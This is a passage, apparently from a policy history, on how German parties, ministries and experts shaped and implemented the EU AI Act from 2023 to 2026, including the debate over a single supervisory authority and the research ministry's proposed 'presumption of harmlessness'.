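| Final AI Act | Documents the model, informs the start-up, has a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training data; has further duties if the model poses systemic risk | Meets the high-risk requirements and completes a conformity assessment before sale |

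The start-up carries the main burden in all three cases, but the amount of help it can demand differs. If the program ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the start-up has to find out whether its own settings or the model caused this. Under the three-country paper, it would have depended on the developer's model card, and the developer would have risked little by writing a poor one. Under the final Act, it is legally entitled to information about the model's capabilities and limits, but not to a model free of bias.

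The FDP group asked more of the developer in January than the government did in November. Its paper included requirements for the quality of the system, whereas the final Act contains no general accuracy standard for ordinary models. The word "realistic" left room to weaken the paper's requirements, but the group accepted that the original developer should meet some.

If the developer releases the model as open source, the FDP group would have limited the developer's liability to its own part of the work. The final Act frees such developers from most of the documentation duties, including the duty to inform firms like the start-up, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The start-up's own duties remain the same, so it may have to find out for itself the information it could otherwise have asked the developer for.

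### What Brandenburg said

There is no known public statement by Brandenburg from 2022 or 2023 on the AI Act or on how the law should treat ChatGPT and foundation models, though he may have discussed them in parliament. His ministry focused mainly on promoting AI and presented an action plan on 7 November 2023. Speaking for the SPD group, Mann (2023) said in *Die deutsche Antwort auf ChatGPT* that the plan considerably expanded the ministry's work on funding and developing AI.

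One remark from inside the ministry survives. In November 2023 the Bundestag's budget committee asked the ministry to plan how AI, and ChatGPT in particular, could make its work more productive. Officials prepared an internal BMBF note (2023), which "PSt MB" approved with a comment in late December. "PSt MB" is Parliamentary State Secretary Mario Brandenburg; Jens Brandenburg appears separately as "PStJB". An aide may have written the comment down, but the note attributes it to Mario Brandenburg.

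Brandenburg proposed sorting the plan by time. The first stage would cover what was already happening, including work on a chatbot and permission to use ChatGPT. The next stage might include F13, an assistant for public officials based on Aleph Alpha's models, or a language model built on the ministry's own data. In the long term he wanted to redesign the process for awarding research funding. He saw the committee's request as a good opportunity to collect and present the ministry's ideas.

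The comment shows that Brandenburg was keen to use language models in government, including for one of his ministry's central tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of his views on regulation. The officials had warned that ChatGPT was not yet suitable for productive use because it used people's inputs for training, and they wanted the plan to take account of the coming AI Act. Brandenburg addresses neither point in the legible part of his comment, though he may have seen no need to repeat what his officials had written.

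## 2024: Germany's approval and the application of the Act

At the start of 2024, it was still uncertain whether Germany would approve the AI Act. Negotiators had reached a deal in December, but the member states had not yet voted on it, and the FDP opposed parts of the text. France also had reservations. If Germany and France had both withheld their votes, they would have needed only a few smaller states to join them to block the law.

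In the European Parliament, the FDP objected on grounds of civil liberties. Svenja Hahn, who followed the Act for the liberal group, criticised the rules on biometric recognition in public places. Table.Media reported that she also complained that Spain had made the written text depart from what the negotiators had agreed. In Berlin, the digital minister Volker Wissing wanted lighter requirements for companies. Hahn's aim was different, presumably tighter limits on surveillance, but either change would have reopened the deal.

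Brandenburg's own minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, was more positive. On 23 January, a week before Wissing gave way, she spoke at a research ministry workshop in Brussels. According to the FDP's *EU in die KI-Spitzenposition bringen* (2024), she called the Act an important success for transparency, safety and reliability. She accepted that AI could worsen disinformation, surveillance and cybercrime, but said that Europe needed more than rulebooks and that research should be free of unnecessary constraints.

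German AI companies did not want the Act to fail either. On 26 January their association, KI Bundesverband (2024), which has about 450 members, criticised the Act's definition of AI, as the FDP group had done a year earlier, but warned that rejecting the Act might do more harm than passing it. With European elections approaching and a new Commission due to take office afterwards, companies in conventional industries might have spent months not knowing which rules would apply to their AI products. The association asked whether a political signal was worth that uncertainty. This weakened Wissing's case, because the companies he wanted to help were more worried about further delay than about flawed rules.

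On 30 January Wissing dropped his opposition. He called the result an "acceptable compromise" and said he had achieved improvements that would spare small and medium-sized firms disproportionate requirements. He gave no details, according to Reuters' *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*. Since he was accepting the December deal, he had probably won any such improvements earlier in the negotiations. According to Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024), he also promised that Germany would use the "maximum scope" in applying the Act to avoid double regulation. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2024), however, reported that Wissing was isolated from the coalition partners and had to give in.

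The SPD was relieved. In *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*, Marvi and Zorn (2024) argued that people needed the Act to protect them from discrimination, broad surveillance and manipulation, and that it would give companies legal certainty. They would have liked stricter rules in places, but thought it would be fatal to throw away years of negotiation. Like Wissing, they wanted to use the scope left to the member states, but he hoped to spare companies duplicate rules, while they hoped to add protection at work and against biometric identification.

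When the ambassadors approved the Act on 2 February, the Green-led economics ministry said the Act aimed to promote innovation, build trust and keep the use of AI compatible with fundamental rights and security (BMWK, 2024).

### One authority or several

Wissing's promise depended on decisions Germany had yet to make. The digital industry association Bitkom (2024) had said on the day he gave way that the Act's effect would depend above all on how authorities interpreted and applied it. Politicians and companies often called for "innovation-friendly" implementation, and two Bundestag hearings on 15 May 2024 gave experts a chance to explain what that would involve.

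The digital committee heard eight experts and Kilian Groß, a European Commission official. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), Groß said that Germany could not add requirements for putting AI products on the market because the Act applied directly. He said Germany could restrict how people used these products, for example at work, and had to choose the authorities that would supervise the Act.

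That choice was difficult because Germany already had many authorities that check products on the market, from toys to chemicals. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, recalled hearing that there were 200 or 300. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association feared that divided responsibility would lead to slower procedures and contradictory decisions. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv also wanted one point of contact, so that people with complaints would not have to go from office to office.

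Robert Kilian, a board member of the AI association, proposed assigning supervision to an existing federal body such as the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. He warned against leaving it to the 16 states, citing the experience with data protection. Founders had told him that they had to deal much more intensively with the authorities in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich. He still wanted specialist bodies to remain responsible for their own fields. The financial regulator BaFin, for instance, already supervised banks that had to test AI used to model credit risk.

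Glauner thought no single authority could understand AI in both farming and mechanical engineering, and that data protection officials should not be in charge. Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, saw arguments for either the network agency or the data protection authorities, but advised against creating a new body because there was too little time. Whichever authority took over would need staff who understood fundamental rights as well as product testing.

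The constitution complicated a compromise between federal and state supervision. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, argued that Germany could assign supervision to a federal authority or leave it to the states, but could not have a federal AI centre work jointly with state authorities. He considered this forbidden "mixed administration", in which the two levels share a task that one of them should be responsible for. He favoured a federal authority, with the states perhaps running advice centres. The conference of the states' digital ministers (DMK) also wanted a federal body to supervise AI in the economy, but believed that such a body could supervise the states' own authorities only after a treaty or a constitutional amendment. It noted that Roth-Isigkeit disagreed.

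### Approvals, sandboxes and small firms

Double regulation is easiest to see in medicine. A company that sells software for finding tumours on scans already needs approval under medical device law. If a separate AI authority also examined the software, the company might have to present similar evidence twice. Fetic and Kilian wanted to build on the existing specialist authorities, and Kilian also wanted to keep the established system for accrediting testing bodies, so that companies would deal with people they knew. This would reduce paperwork without removing any of the Act's requirements.

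Büttner-Thiel asked for easy access to regulatory sandboxes. She also suggested that one team in the authority should advise firms and another should check compliance, because a start-up would hesitate to show an unfinished product to an official whose job was to find faults in it. She cited Britain as a place where this separation worked. However, an adviser may learn of a danger that the inspectors ought to know about, and she did not explain when the advisers should tell them.

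Small firms also needed help with the conformity assessment. Kilian said carmakers had decades of experience with approval procedures and could hire any number of consultants, but nobody had experience with the new assessment for AI. European standards bodies were still writing the technical standards on how to meet the requirements. Kilian wanted the standards by the summer or autumn of 2025, so that companies would have enough time before the high-risk rules applied. He also worried that smaller German firms had too little say in the standards.

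The FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser concentrated on this kind of help. He asked how the authority could best advise start-ups, keep sandboxes simple and make it easy for firms to approach officials. Glauner still questioned whether AI should be regulated in advance at all, as the FDP once had. He told the committee that the Act was unnecessary because other laws already covered AI, and that any new rules should be sector-specific, which is close to item 17 of Brandenburg's 2021 motion. At this hearing, however, Barbara Benkstein of the AfD, not the FDP, questioned Glauner about revising or repealing the Act.

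The research committee had met that morning to discuss a CDU/CSU motion on promoting AI. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024), Jörg Bienert, the AI association's president, said that the long negotiations over the Act had hindered innovation. Büttner-Thiel reported the same morning that founders had set up 341 AI start-ups in Germany in 2023, two thirds more than the year before. The negotiations clearly did not stop people from founding companies, but Bienert could still be right, because the excitement over ChatGPT may have outweighed the uncertainty. Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist in Darmstadt, saw a shortage of computing power, which relaxing the Act would not have fixed. With help from the research ministry, his research centre had built a computer with about 700 graphics processors, while Meta had 10,000.

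### Protection at work and in public places

Trade unions and civil society groups wanted Germany to use its freedom to add rules. Oliver Suchy of the trade union confederation DGB asked for a compulsory assessment of how an AI system would affect employees before an employer introduced it. Works councils often heard about such systems only after management had decided. Because a system might continue to learn, he also wanted works councils to keep a say once it was running. He thought image recognition on a production line needed less scrutiny than software used in personnel decisions.

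A workplace assessment of the program that ranks job applicants might catch faults caused by the employer's own settings. It would also take up a small employer's time, and Suchy said the DGB was still working out how to put the duty into law. Armand Zorn of the SPD asked him for specific proposals on both the assessment and the works councils, in line with what Zorn and Marvi had announced in February.

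Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines the social effects of automated decisions, wanted a public register of all AI used by German authorities. The EU's planned database would cover only a small part of these systems. He also asked for a complete ban on biometric identification in public, including searches of recorded footage, because these might encourage the police to keep recordings longer. Ehrig asked for the ban to cover private companies too.

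These demands were closer to the coalition agreement and to what the FDP group had asked for in January 2023 than to the German position in Brussels. Funke-Kaiser did not ask about them. Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the committee, wanted little bureaucracy for companies but a powerful supervisory authority. She asked Ehrig what an independent advisory board on AI would do. Ehrig wanted it to include civil society and to be able to request information about particular systems.

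### The research ministry's paper

Brandenburg is not known to have spoken publicly about the AI Act in 2024. The record of the research committee's hearing does not list him among the speakers, and the ministry officials whom Rößner welcomed in the afternoon came from the economics and justice ministries. The document most closely connected to him is a discussion paper his ministry, the BMBF, produced in summer 2024, *Offensive für Technologieoffenheit*. "Openness to technology" was a favourite FDP phrase for letting technologies compete without the state ruling any out. The paper covers fusion energy, plant breeding, stem cells and synthetic fuels as well as AI, and lists no author.

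The ministry wanted Germany to implement the Act with little bureaucracy, secure exemptions for research and development, and more involvement of AI researchers. It also wanted sandboxes to be open to research, and researchers to have access to data generated under the new rules. Most of this was compatible with what experts had proposed in May. Access to the data could also improve supervision, since independent researchers might find faults that a provider had missed.

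The ministry wanted to "rigorously" keep the existing research exemption and make it easier to turn research into a product. Under the exemption, a university team can develop a program for choosing job applicants as a pure research project without meeting the high-risk requirements, but a company founded to sell it must meet them all. The ministry did not explain which requirements it would ease for such a company.

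More radically, the ministry suggested that the EU might add a "presumption of harmlessness" to the Act, under which companies could develop and market AI until the responsible authority presented objective and compelling reasons against it. This would have reversed the Act's treatment of high-risk systems only months after Germany had approved it.

The presumption resembles item 17 of the 2021 motion, which also placed the burden of proof on the state. It goes further than the FDP group's January 2023 paper, which accepted prior checks for high-risk systems. Brandenburg may therefore have liked the idea, and as a member of the ministry's leadership he may have helped shape it. But many in the FDP shared that outlook, and Stark-Watzinger, not Brandenburg, was responsible for the ministry's policy. The ministry's paper was also not government policy. The ministry presented it as a first contribution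 to a debate and called the presumption only "conceivable".

The government as a whole had decided very little about how to apply the Act. In its answers of September 2024, published by the Bundestag, it could not yet say what role the Federal Network Agency or the data protection authorities would have. It had set aside no money in the 2025 budget for the implementing law because the plans were not ready. The cabinet was due to discuss a bill in the first quarter of 2025, but by then the coalition had broken up and Brandenburg had left office.

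### After Brandenburg left the ministry

On 10 February 2025 Christian Dürr, then chairman of the FDP group, called for a revision of the Act. In the FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren* (2025), he argued that business models should come first and regulation afterwards. He wanted to keep research and development free of requirements and to exempt the underlying AI models altogether. The group's 2023 paper had accepted some duties for the developers of such models. Two weeks after Dürr's call, the FDP lost all its seats in the Bundestag.

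The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws, addressed some of the same complaints. The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards and guidelines. The digital industry association BVDW welcomed this because companies could not reliably meet requirements that had not yet been specified. The FDP group had asked for practical guides well before the rules applied, so the proposal partly met its concern. But a later start would not remove the conformity assessment or create the presumption of harmlessness that Brandenburg's ministry had suggested.

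Germany's implementing law came to its final debate and vote in the Bundestag on 11 June 2026, as announced in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026). The digital minister, Wildberger, had explained the bill in March in *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026). Existing authorities would supervise AI in their own fields, while the Federal Network Agency would coordinate them, run a sandbox, advise companies and receive complaints from the public. The bill met liberal requests for sandboxes, help for small firms and familiar contacts, though the SPD, consumer groups and industry had asked for parts of it too. The agency's coordinating role resembles the arrangement Roth-Isigkeit had considered unconstitutional, whereas Wildberger cited the constitution as a reason not to centralise further. Bitkom (2026) called the design pragmatic but warned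 that the states might still interpret the Act in 16 different ways.
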